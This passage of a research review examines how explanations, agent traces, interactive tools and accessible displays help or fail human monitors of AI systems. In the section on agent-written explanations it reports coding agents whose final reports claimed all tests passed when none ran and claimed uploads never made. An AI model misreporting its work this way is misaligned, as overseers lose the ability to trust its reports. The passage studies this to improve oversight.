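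The rise in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were much less sure when they accepted a wrong answer (3.6) than when they accepted a right one (5.0). With the new interface, they were about equally sure either way (4.8 and 4.7). The doubt that might have prompted a monitor to check again or ask a colleague had disappeared.

The researchers suggest that the green ticks may be partly to blame. They had prepared the specifications by hand from the agent's trace and ticked requirements that the trace wrongly described as met, so some of the agent's mistakes appeared with a green tick.

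Twelve people are enough to discover common problems with a display. A difficulty that affects a quarter of users has a 97% chance of appearing in a random sample of 12. But 12 people are too few to measure modest effects. If each tries two displays, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations with the same probability would take roughly 240 people. The accuracy result is therefore compatible with a large benefit or a moderate harm. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it and is based on only 11 missed errors per interface.

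Zhang and colleagues found something similar, which makes the overall pattern more credible. Their interface selects the web pages an agent relied on and shows them live, with the agent's filters and searches still in place. In a study with 14 people, it cut the average time for correctly completed tasks from 168 to 130 seconds and raised confidence from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, but not significantly. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right one 68% of the time with this interface and 61% with the ordinary display. Some people used the pages to begin their own investigation, but others only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions.

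Saving time is still useful. A monitor who checks each task faster can check more of them, or spend longer on the risky ones.

### When the agent writes its own explanation

All of these displays depend to some extent on the agent's own account of its work, which may be incomplete or unsound. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with the software's automatic log of their actions. Across 5,115 sessions, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average. Some omission is reasonable, since the median session had 59 actions and a report covering them all would be as long as the log. But a monitor who reads only the report sees very little of what the agent did.

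The reports can also include misleading statements. One report stated that all tests had passed, although the log showed that the agent had searched the test files without running any tests. Another described changes as uploaded when the agent had never uploaded them. The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. This finding relies on a coarse measure that compares only broad types of action, such as reading and writing files, and it does not show why the reports follow the plan. Still, the finding suggests that reports are least reliable about the process when the agent has improvised, which is when a monitor most needs to know what happened.

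The reasons a model writes down can also differ from what drove its output. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this by removing one step of a model's written reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models available in early 2026, it changed less than 18% of the time. In the reasoning model o4-mini, it changed 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% of the time on medical questions. A step whose removal makes no difference may still be true, since the model could have reached the same answer in several ways, but a monitor cannot assume that the step caused the answer. The test used short problems, not long agent tasks.

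An explanation's fluency is not evidence that it is sound. Designers can link each claim about an action to the log entry for that action, and each claim about a result to the action that verified it. The claim "All tests pass" would link to a test run, or carry a warning if there was none. This would let the monitor check what the agent did, even where its stated reasons remain uncertain.

### Auditing afterwards, watching live and steering

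Monitors can shape an agent's work before it starts, check it while it is under way, and check it after it finishes. Passi and Singh studied these three practices partly through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. Their cases show how oversight can fail but don't establish how often it does.

Auditing an agent's actions afterwards can reveal faults that a check of its output would miss. In one case, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used data from only one fly. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted range and would have passed a check of the output alone. A less typical fly would have produced a wrong answer. The researchers found the fault only by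 reviewing how the agent had produced the number.

A monitor who watches an agent live may be able to stop an error before later steps build on it, but has to follow a record that changes as the agent acts. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few cues that would reveal a serious problem, instead of everything the agent does. The laboratory's researchers did not watch their agents continuously, but one of them demonstrated such a cue. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if two lines plotting their positions do not rise and fall in turn, something has already gone wrong.

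A cue like this catches only some faults. For example, Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between the two without adjusting the indices can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot will still look plausible.

Steering, as Passi and Singh use the term, happens before the agent starts. The user limits which files and services the agent can reach, requires approval for certain actions, and tells the agent how to do the task. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how detailed these instructions should be. In one small experiment, an agent did slightly worse with minimal instructions, but detailed instructions made it generate more text, which cost more. Detailed instructions also take work to write, which reduces the benefit of delegating the task.

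Detailed instructions can make auditing easier because they give the monitor something specific to check the trace against. Telling the agent to calculate an average for each fly might have prevented the error in the fruit fly task, and would at least have made it easier to spot. But people can write such an instruction only if they foresee the shortcut, so steering cannot replace checks during or after the run.

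## Interactivity: questioning, exploring and correcting

Unlike a trace, which the monitor just reads, some explanations respond to the monitor, and designers call many of these interactive. The term covers four abilities, and the hospital program that looks for bleeding in head scans could offer any one of them without the others.

| What the monitor does | Example with the hospital program | What changes |
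|---|---|---|
| Opens more detail | Clicks on an alarm to see which patch of the scan raised it | The display |
| Asks a follow-up or what-if question | Asks whether a patch a third smaller would still have raised the alarm | What the monitor knows |
| Corrects the model through its explanation | Tells the program that the patch is a movement artefact and should not count as a sign of bleeding | How the program treats later scans |
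| Intervenes in the system's action | Rejects the alarm for this patient | What happens to this patient |

Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023), in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, reviewed 48 studies of interactive explanations and sorted the techniques into the three kinds in their title. Roughly, the user selects what to see (selective), changes something and watches the result (mutable), or holds a conversation (dialogic). These labels describe how a person gets information, not whether that person can also change the system.

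Correcting a model through its explanations is part of interactive machine learning, in which people help train a model by reacting to its output. The internet radio described earlier worked partly this way. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) gives an overview of the field.

An intervention can look like a correction on the screen, but it changes only the current case. If a radiologist rejects a false alarm without correcting the model, the model will make the same mistake again. Correcting the model may help later patients, but the radiologist still has to stop the current alarm from reaching the emergency team.

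### Why intervening is a separate requirement

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that designers should plan for intervention as carefully as for automation. Herrmann defines intervention more narrowly than this report does, as a temporary, unplanned change after which the system resumes its normal work. This excludes emergency stops, because they end the process, and permanent changes to the system, which Herrmann calls reconfiguration.

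Emergency braking in trucks shows why the time limit matters. When a car joins the motorway close in front of a truck, the system may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a set time and signals when it is active again. If drivers press the button at every motorway entrance, someone should reconfigure the system.

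Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they take. Suppose an AI at an industrial plant warns that a pump needs replacing because its pressure is fluctuating. At the lowest level, the operator rejects the warning. With more effort, the operator can adjust the decision in this case or raise the threshold at which fluctuations trigger a warning. At the fourth level, the operator experiments, for instance by checking whether past correct warnings would still have appeared under the higher threshold. The two highest levels involve future cases and several connected processes, where the effects are harder to foresee.

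The fourth level overlaps with what-if questions, but it involves experimenting on the live system rather than only on the model, which can be expensive. Herrmann's operator might also keep a spare pump ready and ignore the warning to find out how long the current one lasts.

Finer interventions depend more on explanations. Herrmann says that people can intervene only if they can tell where an intervention is possible, whether it would be useful and what it would do, but this is too strong for the simplest cases. A driver who sees children approaching can pause an automatic parking system without knowing anything about its software. If the car is about to roll over the soil around a tree, the driver can take over, but to choose a better remedy they need to know whether a camera is dirty or the software does not treat soil as an obstacle.

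A calculation for the pump, using invented figures, shows how the two requirements depend on each other. Replacing a pump costs €1,000, and ignoring a correct warning causes a breakdown costing €10,000. 30% of warnings are correct. By questioning the system, the operator can divide the warnings into two equal groups, one 55% correct and the other 5% correct. The table gives the average cost per warning if the operator makes the best use of what is available.

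| | Operator cannot reject warnings | Operator can reject warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Operator cannot ask questions | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Operator can ask questions | €1,000 | €750 |

An operator who can ask questions but can't reject warnings still pays for replacements they know are probably unnecessary. If the operator can reject warnings but can't ask questions, they should accept them all, because rejecting them all would cost €3,000 per warning. An operator with both abilities saves €250 by replacing the pump in the first group and rejecting the warnings in the second, where the expected cost of a breakdown is only €500.

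Each ability can sometimes be useful alone. An operator who can hear that the pump is running smoothly has evidence that did not come from the system, and one who can only ask questions may persuade an engineer to reconfigure the system. But a chatbot does not give its user the power to intervene. Herrmann mentions welfare fraud detection systems whose decisions take effect without anyone being able to intervene. A caseworker with a perfect explainer for such a system could tell a claimant exactly why the payments had stopped, but could not restart them.

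Herrmann derived the six levels by analysis rather than experiment, and knows of no complete interface built on these principles. The argument for treating intervention as a separate requirement is sound, but there is no evidence yet about which levels a human monitor can manage under pressure.

### How a conversational explainer answers a question

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes TalkToModel, a system that lets people question a prediction model in ordinary English. The system works with models that make predictions from tables of data, such as one that predicts diabetes from age, glucose level and body mass index.

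Suppose a nurse asks what the model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their BMI were 10 points higher. TalkToModel answers in three steps:

1. A language model translates the question into commands. Here they select the patients over 30, run the prediction model, add 10 to each BMI and run it again.
2. The software carries out the commands on the prediction model and the data.
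3. It inserts the results into prewritten sentences. In this case, the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of these patients, and for 69.9% with the higher BMI.

The nurse can then ask how important BMI is "for these people". The software has a command that retrieves the last selection, so it interprets "these people" as patients over 30.

A question about importance needs an extra step, because different methods give different answers. TalkToModel computes importance scores with SHAP and with four versions of LIME, then chooses the set that best matches the model's behaviour. To compare them, it adds small random changes to the features that each method ranks highest and measures how much the prediction moves:

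score = the sum, for k = 1 to K, of the average of |f(x) − f(x with noise added to its top k features)|

Here f(x) is the model's predicted probability for patient x, and K is half the number of features. A higher score means a better match. This automates the accuracy test described earlier, but it covers only small changes around one case.

The translation step is a weak point. Slack and colleagues paid people to rephrase test questions and checked whether the system translated them into exactly the right commands. The best language model did so for 64% to 77% of questions across three datasets, but for only 24% to 51% of questions that required combinations of commands absent from its training data. Some of the mismatches may have been harmless. But the software forces every translation to be a valid command, so a mistranslated question can produce a clear and accurate answer to a different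 question. The prewritten sentences repeat the conditions, such as "age greater than 30", so an attentive user can notice the mistake. Modern language models would probably translate better, but the user would still need this check.

In a user study, 45 health workers and 13 people with training in machine learning answered ten questions about the diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a conventional dashboard. If skipped questions count as failures, the health workers got 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required them to find the right tab, select the right patient and rank the features. One physical therapist said that with the dashboard you have to search for information "that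 you don't actually know where it is".

These differences are large, but the researchers supplied the questions. The study therefore shows that conversation helps people find an answer once they know what to ask, which is only part of a monitor's job. TalkToModel can also identify which patients the model usually gets wrong, which would be particularly useful to a monitor. For patients over 30, its answer included a group of 53 for whom the model was wrong 62% of the time, but a health worker would learn this only by thinking to ask.

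A conversational explainer can also use a language model to write its answers, which makes them more flexible but harder to verify. If someone asks a language model to explain its own output, there may be no separate analysis behind the reply, and a follow-up question produces more text of the same kind. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues described earlier, such explanations usually helped to predict a model's behaviour, but some were misleading. So that users can check the answers, designers can have the software run an analysis for each question and show the result next to the generated text.

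### Does exploring a model improve understanding?

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared interactive and static explanations in an online study of 199 people. The algorithm being explained sorted graduate school applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. In the interactive versions, participants could change an applicant's details and watch the decision update, while in the static versions they could not. One interactive version and one static version also had a chart showing how the applicant's details added up to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the details the algorithm considered.

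The test had 12 questions, such as which of two changes would improve an applicant's chances more. Many people would guess that better grades help even if they had learned nothing about the algorithm, so the researchers hid the names of three details and asked how changing those details would affect the decision.

| Explanation | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
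| Static, no chart | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Static, with chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, no chart | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, with chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

With interactivity, people gave about two more correct answers but took nearly five minutes longer. With the chart, they gave about one more correct answer without taking significantly longer. The chart improved people's understanding of the algorithm, but they did not feel that they understood it better. None of the interfaces affected trust.

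It is less clear that the interaction itself helped. People who can change the inputs can see the algorithm's decision on any applicant they like, so they may learn more because they have more information. Cheng and colleagues also say that participants spent the time using the interfaces to answer the quiz, so some may have found answers by trying out the changes the questions described.

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tried to separate the effect of control from the effect of information. They gave 64 students half an hour to work out how a model classified cases with abstract features labelled A to E. Everyone could generate as many counterfactuals as they wanted. One group used sliders to set which features the counterfactuals could change and how readily. The software set the sliders at random for a second group,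 and the settings never changed for a third.

The three groups did not differ in measured understanding or satisfaction. People who controlled the sliders reported the most mental demand and frustration, and those with fixed settings rated their own understanding highest. With about 21 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Every group could also keep asking for new counterfactuals, so there was no comparison group without exploration. Still, the results suggest that designers should not add controls merely to make an explanation more interactive.

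*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* found that talking about an explanation improved people's comprehension where just reading it had not. But few researchers measure what users have understood from interactive explanations, and many judge the explanations by user satisfaction instead, as Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*.

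### Does it help people catch errors?

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested how static and interactive explanations affect people's decisions. Participants predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, whether defendants would reoffend within two years, or what someone's profession was from a short biography. Each task had 1,296 participants, divided among six combinations of help during practice and help during the test. The static explanation coloured the features that mattered most to the AI's prediction. The interactive one also let people edit a defendant's profile, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed.

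Half of the 20 test cases came from groups missing from the AI's training data, such as defendants under 25. The AI was less accurate on these, so seeing its reasoning had a good chance of helping people. But interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over static ones in any task, on either kind of case, and they did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions. In both tasks about defendants, however, people were more likely to call the AI's help useful when it was interactive.

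The researchers also asked people which features had most influenced their decisions about defendants. In the pretrial task, people with interactive explanations were more likely to name age and type of offence, and less likely to name prior convictions, which were a better guide to the outcome. Liu and colleagues suggest that people used the tool to reinforce their existing biases. This part of the study was exploratory, but the finding is consistent with a weakness of what-if tools. Users choose what to test, and may test only what they already believe is important.

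*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared explanations given through a conversation with explanations given through a dashboard. Each of the 306 participants judged ten loan applications. For each application, they made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction, and then made a final decision. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions. The others could also consult five kinds of explanation, including importance scores, counterfactuals and a what-if tool, through either the dashboard or a conversation. In one version of the conversation, which was scripted, people chose questions from menus. In another, they typed whatever they liked, and a system built on the language model GPT-4 selected an explanation and wrote the answer.

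| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted conversation | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Switched to the AI's correct answer when they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Average time for the whole study | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the explanations made people much more likely to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. The effect was largest with the language model, whose users gave up a correct answer in about nine cases out of ten. Each person could face only about three AI errors, so the individual rates are rough, but the difference between the language model and dashboard groups is statistically significant.

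The paper's abstract reports that conversation led to better understanding than the dashboard, but the test in the paper found no significant difference in people's ratings of their understanding. On an objective measure, which compared the features people considered important with those that mattered to the AI, users of the language model did significantly worse than the other groups with explanations.

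GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might give more accurate answers. That would not necessarily reduce overreliance, because the explanations could correctly describe how the AI reached a wrong prediction.

This may also be why exploring a model can improve understanding without helping people catch its errors. If a loan officer raises an applicant's income and the AI's prediction changes, the officer learns that income affects the prediction, but not whether this applicant will repay. An error is a mismatch between the model and the world, and a what-if tool shows only the model. The tool can help expose an error if the monitor also knows, for example, that a feature the prediction depends on is irrelevant or that someone entered a figure wrongly.

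Intuition is a poor substitute for such knowledge. In a pilot study by Liu and colleagues, one participant objected that the AI associated violent offences with a lower risk of breaking release terms, which seemed backwards. The researchers suggest this may be because people facing serious charges are more careful.

### Thinking about the system, or feeling that one understands it

The usual argument for interactivity comes from education and psychology. People learn by forming a guess, testing it and revising it, and they explain things to each other through questions and answers. A static explanation doesn't let them do either. Cheng and colleagues' results support this argument, at least for learning how a simple algorithm behaves.

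He and colleagues propose that interaction can instead strengthen the illusion of explanatory depth, which *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) describes as people's belief that they understand a system in more detail than they do. A person who gets fluent answers to several questions may feel well informed without learning when the system fails. In the loan study, people who rated their understanding, their trust and the explanations more highly also tended to overrely on the AI more.

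That correlation does not establish the illusion, because people who trust technology in general may both give high ratings and accept more advice. To show the illusion directly, researchers would have to compare what people think they understand with what they can demonstrate, before and after the interaction. The slider experiment also counts against a simple version of the theory, because the people with the most control did not feel they understood the most. Struggling with the sliders may have made them aware of what they did not know. Bertrand and colleagues also found conflicting results on overconfidence and mental effort across the studies they reviewed.

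Prompting people to reflect is not an easy solution. He et al. tested a version of the scripted conversation that pointed people to the three features behind their own first decision and compared these with the AI's reasons. This should have encouraged critical thinking, but trust and reliance did not differ significantly from the ordinary version. When the AI was wrong, participants kept their own correct answers 26% of the time, compared with 23% in the ordinary version.

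The evidence for overreliance is therefore stronger than the evidence for its cause. Smooth conversation may well contribute, since it removes the small difficulties that might reveal a gap in someone's understanding. A what-if tool could restore some of that difficulty by prompting the monitor to predict the result before showing it, so that a wrong guess would be hard to overlook. The experiments above did not test this.

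### Opening detail in stages

Staged disclosure, which designers often call progressive disclosure, starts with a short explanation and lets the user open more detail. It seems to solve the problem of how much to say, because a busy monitor can stop early and a worried one can read on.

In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested explanations of an AI system's training data with 32 people. They compared summaries with detailed explanations, and explanations shown all at once with those revealed in stages. According to Anik's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, the system recommended real estate, and each participant saw one of the four combinations. Participants rated their mental workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire and wrote a critique of the system.

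The detailed explanations increased workload, but people preferred them and reported more trust and better understanding. Staged disclosure did not effectively reduce the workload, though it made people feel they had learned more.

With 16 people on each side, a comparison had a good chance of detecting only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, so staging may still save some effort. One reason to expect little saving is that a person who opens every stage reads as much as before and also has to decide each time whether to continue. Staging saves effort only for people who stop early, and it is safe only if they have already seen what they need. The first stage should therefore include anything that could change a monitor's decision to intervene. For example, a warning that the hospital program often mistakes movement for bleeding should appear beside the alarm, while the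 method for calculating the probability can be shown after a click.

### No time to ask, or no idea what to ask

Asking questions takes time. In the loan study, the language model group spent 40 minutes longer than the group without explanations, or up to four minutes per application. Some of the extra time was compulsory, because participants had to look at two kinds of explanation before they could finish a conversation. But even TalkToModel's quick users needed over a minute per question, whereas a Waymo agent has to respond within seconds.

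Monitors could ask their questions during training rather than while working. A participant in Liu and colleagues' pilot study used the what-if tool only for the first few examples and said, "Once I get it in training, I don't need them when I predict." In the main experiment, some groups practised with interactive or static explanations and then worked without any. Their accuracy did not differ significantly. However, they practised on only five or six examples, far fewer than a professional monitor could.

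Even monitors who have time may not know what to ask. Another participant in the same pilot study said of the what-if tool, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." People tended either to leave the tool alone or to play with it at great length, so the researchers added a video with an example and a reminder to use it. He and colleagues gave users of the language model five suggested questions. Such suggestions help people start but cover only what the designers anticipated.

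A tool that waits for questions can also limit what people investigate. In an earlier study by Anik and Bunt, 39 people criticised an automated hiring system after receiving information about its training data as a story or as questions and answers. The format affected what they criticised and how accurate they were. *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, Anik's summary, adds that people with the question format were more precise but investigated only what they already suspected. The published abstract does not mention this result, so it needs confirmation. It is plausible, because a radiologist who does not suspect that the patient moved will not ask whether movement could have caused the alarm.

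The system therefore has to give some answers without being asked. For a monitor in a hurry, the most useful what-if question is often what each available intervention would do. Herrmann recommends that an interface present the possible interventions and make their effects easy to find out, and that the system sometimes explain a decision when a user moves to override it. In Austin, the software could have predicted what the car would do after each reply before it sent the prompt, and labelled the "No" button "car will drive on". The agent could then have seen the consequence without asking. But the label would depend on the software's forecast, which is least reliable in the unfamiliar situations that lead a car to request help.

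## Accessibility: who can perceive, read and use an explanation

A button labelled "car will drive on" helps a monitor only if they can see the label and understand it. Some writers on explainable AI call an explanation accessible if people without technical training can follow it, and others if people with disabilities can use it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use the word for explanations that let end users take part in improving a model. An explanation can be accessible in one sense but not in another, as these invented examples from the hospital program show. (A screen reader is software that reads the contents of a screen aloud or sends them to a braille display.)

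| Explanation of an alarm | Can people without technical training follow it? | Can people with disabilities use it? | Can users improve the program through it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red and green heat map with the caption "Red areas look most like bleeding" | Yes | Not if they can't tell red from green | No |
| A list of SHAP scores that works with a screen reader | No | Yes, if they know what the scores mean | No |
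| An outline of the suspect patch, which the radiologist can redraw with a mouse to retrain the program | Yes | Not if they can't use a mouse | Yes |

These senses are easy to confuse. Stodt, Reich and Knahl, in *Demystifying XAI*, list nine requirements for explanations that health workers and other people without AI expertise can understand. One is to use diagrams, graphs and maps, which they call "widely accessible", partly because pictures cross language barriers. Such visuals may be accessible to people without training, but a blind person can't use an explanation that is only a diagram.

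There is little evidence on whether explanations help users improve a model. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), ten novices and ten experts generated and interpreted explanations in DashAI, a tool for building models without programming. The study measured usability and satisfaction, not whether anyone built a better model. In *The Perceptual Gap*, Choudhury (2026) argues that disabled people should take part in every stage of training the models they will use. They usually have a smaller role. For example, they helped collect the data for VizWiz, a set of images for training AI to describe pictures, but people without disabilities wrote the labels and captions.

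### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

People who understand an explanation may still read too much into it. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the UK, about four fifths of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw four explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to determine whether only one of the statements was true.

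One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. People could tell from it whether glucose mattered most, but not whether raising someone's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the chart showed only the size of each measurement's influence, not its direction.

The share of people who correctly judged the statement that the explanation settled varied widely:

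- 85% for a map of how the prediction changed with two of the measurements
- 68% for the bar chart
- 53% for a counterfactual
- 50% for the model itself, written out as an equation or a decision tree

On the other statement, people did best with counterfactuals, but even then only 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer. Guessing among the three options would have given 33%. People who drew an unsupported conclusion were also more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one. The researchers used models simple enough to guarantee that every explanation was accurate, so errors in the explanations did not cause these mistakes.

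In Xuan and colleagues' study, understanding an explanation didn't protect people from reading too much into it. Participants who scored higher on what the explanations did show were not significantly better at recognising what they left out. The evidence is more mixed for the study's conclusion that explanations are more misleading when they are easier to understand. The written-out model was the hardest to understand, but people were not significantly less likely to over-read it than the two easiest explanations. Only counterfactuals did significantly better, and some people may have chosen "cannot infer" because the counterfactual confused them.

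A radiologist could make the same kind of mistake with a heat map. The map shows which part of the scan influenced the program, but the radiologist might take it as evidence that this part contains blood.

Every explanation leaves out a great deal, and warning people about all of it would overwhelm them. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations so that each corrects the likely misreading of the other. Suppose importance scores show that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual could show that a small reduction in blood pressure and a little more exercise would change the prediction. On its own, the counterfactual might suggest that blood pressure and exercise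 matter most, which the scores would correct.

The second explanation should add something new, give a broader or more detailed view, avoid repetition, and share enough context with the first for people to connect them. The paper expresses the new information as

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X;Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in the second explanation and I(X;Y) is the amount it shares with the first. The formula can't choose the pair by itself. For a given second explanation, it gives the highest value when the two share nothing, and people would then struggle to connect them. The researchers have not yet tested the pairs on users. A monitor would also have to read two explanations instead of one, and in the heart example neither shows whether the prediction is right.

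### Jargon and circular explanations

Technical words can make an empty explanation seem satisfying. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, by Cruz and Lombrozo, reports nine experiments in which 6,698 people rated explanations of scientific facts, such as why some sweets give off light when crushed. One explanation was circular and merely restated that crushing the sweets can produce light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves.

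Adding jargon to circular explanations raised satisfaction by 0.68 points on the rating scale but did not make them easier to understand. Adding jargon to complete explanations did not make them more satisfying, and replacing their ordinary words with jargon made them less satisfying.

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the jargon fills it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had a similar effect, so people can't have been learning anything from the terms. The effect shrank when people had to answer a follow-up question or write their own explanation. After writing their own, they rated the circular explanations with jargon 0.42 points lower.

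The experiments measured people's satisfaction with scientific explanations, not their decisions about an AI system. But explanations of AI systems can be circular too. For example, "The classifier returned a supra-threshold posterior for haemorrhage" means only that the program raised the alarm because its estimated probability of bleeding was high enough to raise the alarm. An employer could check whether trainees have noticed the circularity by asking them to explain, in their own words, what would have prevented the alarm.

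### Studies with disabled users

Researchers have rarely tested explanations with disabled people. *A Survey of Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research* (Nwokoye, Peixoto and colleagues, 2024) found four papers among 727 that were relevant to people with sight loss. Only one of the four presented a working system, and it was unclear whether users had tested its explanations. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 user studies, only one of which included participants with a visual impairment. Choudhury found ten relevant papers, five of them by searching nearly 3,000 papers on accessibility. *The Medicalization Gap in Accessible Explainable AI* (2026) found 76 papers that used explainable AI to study or diagnose disabled people and only one that designed explanations for them.

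These counts overlap and use different criteria, so they can't be added together. Five recent studies have involved about 110 people with visual impairments, 78 of them in one online experiment.

The choice of colours affects who can read a heat map. More than 4% of people have a colour vision deficiency, according to *Optimizing colormaps with consideration for color vision deficiency* (Nuñez, Anderton and Renslow, 2017). The paper introduces Cividis, a palette whose brightness rises steadily, designed so that people with and without red-green colour blindness would read it almost identically. *colorspace* (2024), a description of software for choosing colours, simulates how heat maps look to someone with a red-green deficiency. High and low values remain easy to distinguish in a blue-yellow palette whose brightness changes steadily, but not in a rainbow palette.

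In *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), 455 people viewed 16 images with heat maps and judged whether an AI had classified each image correctly. Fifty-five participants said they were colour-blind, and 23 reported low vision or another impairment. Accuracy was 51% overall and did not differ significantly between people with and without impairments, but those with impairments reported less confidence, more effort and less efficiency.

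The table shows these gaps for Cividis and two ordinary palettes. A gap of 0 means no difference, and a gap of 1 would mean that every unimpaired person gave a more favourable rating than every impaired person. A gap of 0.30 means that a randomly chosen unimpaired person would have given a more favourable rating than a randomly chosen impaired person about 65% of the time, ignoring ties.

| Palette | Confidence | Effort | Efficiency |
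|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-white-red | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Labarta and colleagues conclude that the accessible palette failed to close the gap and in some respects widened it, but there are reasons to doubt that the palette did harm. The p-values reported for Cividis and Coolwarm would fit samples of about 110 people, not 455, and differences between palettes in samples that small could be due to chance. The impaired group also included people with low vision, whom a change of colours might not help. And since hardly anyone could use the heat maps to judge the AI, the experiment could not show whether a more legible map leads to better judgments. Participants were 73% confident on average, so the maps did not make them aware of how poorly they were doing.

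### Disabled people as monitors

Only one of the five studies, by Peixoto and colleagues, concerned a monitoring job. The researchers created a fictional monitor, Caroline, a city traffic manager who has been blind from birth, with help from the Canadian National Institute for the Blind. They built a working prototype for her that predicts traffic flow from road sensor data and explains each prediction with LIME or SHAP, in a simplified or a detailed version. Six accessibility experts reviewed it. Ten people with sight loss then signed up to try it, but only three took an active part.

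All three said the simplified explanations gave them a better overall understanding, although the detailed ones contained more information. One said the detailed LIME table was readable, but that its significance would often be unclear to someone completely blind. The researchers did not test whether anyone could use the explanations to spot a bad prediction.

*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) interviewed six people who use AI in daily life to describe their surroundings. When the AI made a mistake, they often blamed their own photograph. They had also developed ways to check its answers, such as scanning a barcode, photographing an object from several angles, or calling a human volunteer. The researchers point out that these methods don't work for AI agents. A user can't photograph an agent's scheduling decision, and a volunteer can't help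 if the agent has already sent the message.

Two research groups have built an equivalent of watching an agent on the screen for blind users, so Sakib and colleagues' further claim that none exists is too strong. For *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), four blind or low-vision people first used an ordinary web agent for a week and had trouble tracking what it did. In 13% of the feasible tasks, there were several suitable options and the agent chose one without asking. For example, it put one sparkling water in the basket without mentioning that others cost the same and had better ratings. The researchers then built Morae, an agent that gives audio feedback on each action and pauses when the user has a choice to make. In a test with ten people, it completed more tasks than the comparison agents, and the choices matched people's preferences better.

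Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave eight blind people an agent whose actions they could follow and review with a screen reader. Over three weeks, the participants issued 1,258 commands on their own computers, and the agent, which ran on GPT-5, fully completed 52.5% of them. In one case, it wrongly reported that Microsoft Word had no option for custom margins. A sighted user could check this by glancing through the menus, but a blind user would have to search them item by item. Participants wanted the agent to ask before important actions, and some avoided giving it sensitive tasks such as banking.

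Both studies show that people can supervise an agent without seeing the screen, but not how many of its errors they catch. Peng and colleagues looked mainly at choices and completed tasks, while Kodandaram and colleagues themselves decided afterwards which commands had succeeded.

There appear to be no comparable experiments with people who are autistic or dyslexic or have ADHD. *Explainable AI for all* (Tielman, Suárez-Figueroa and colleagues, 2024) offers a research plan for people with cognitive disabilities and notes that engineers who work on explanations are often unfamiliar with their needs. None of the five studies focused on motor disabilities either, though someone who can't use a mouse might be able to read an explanation but not intervene in time.

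### Adapting an explanation

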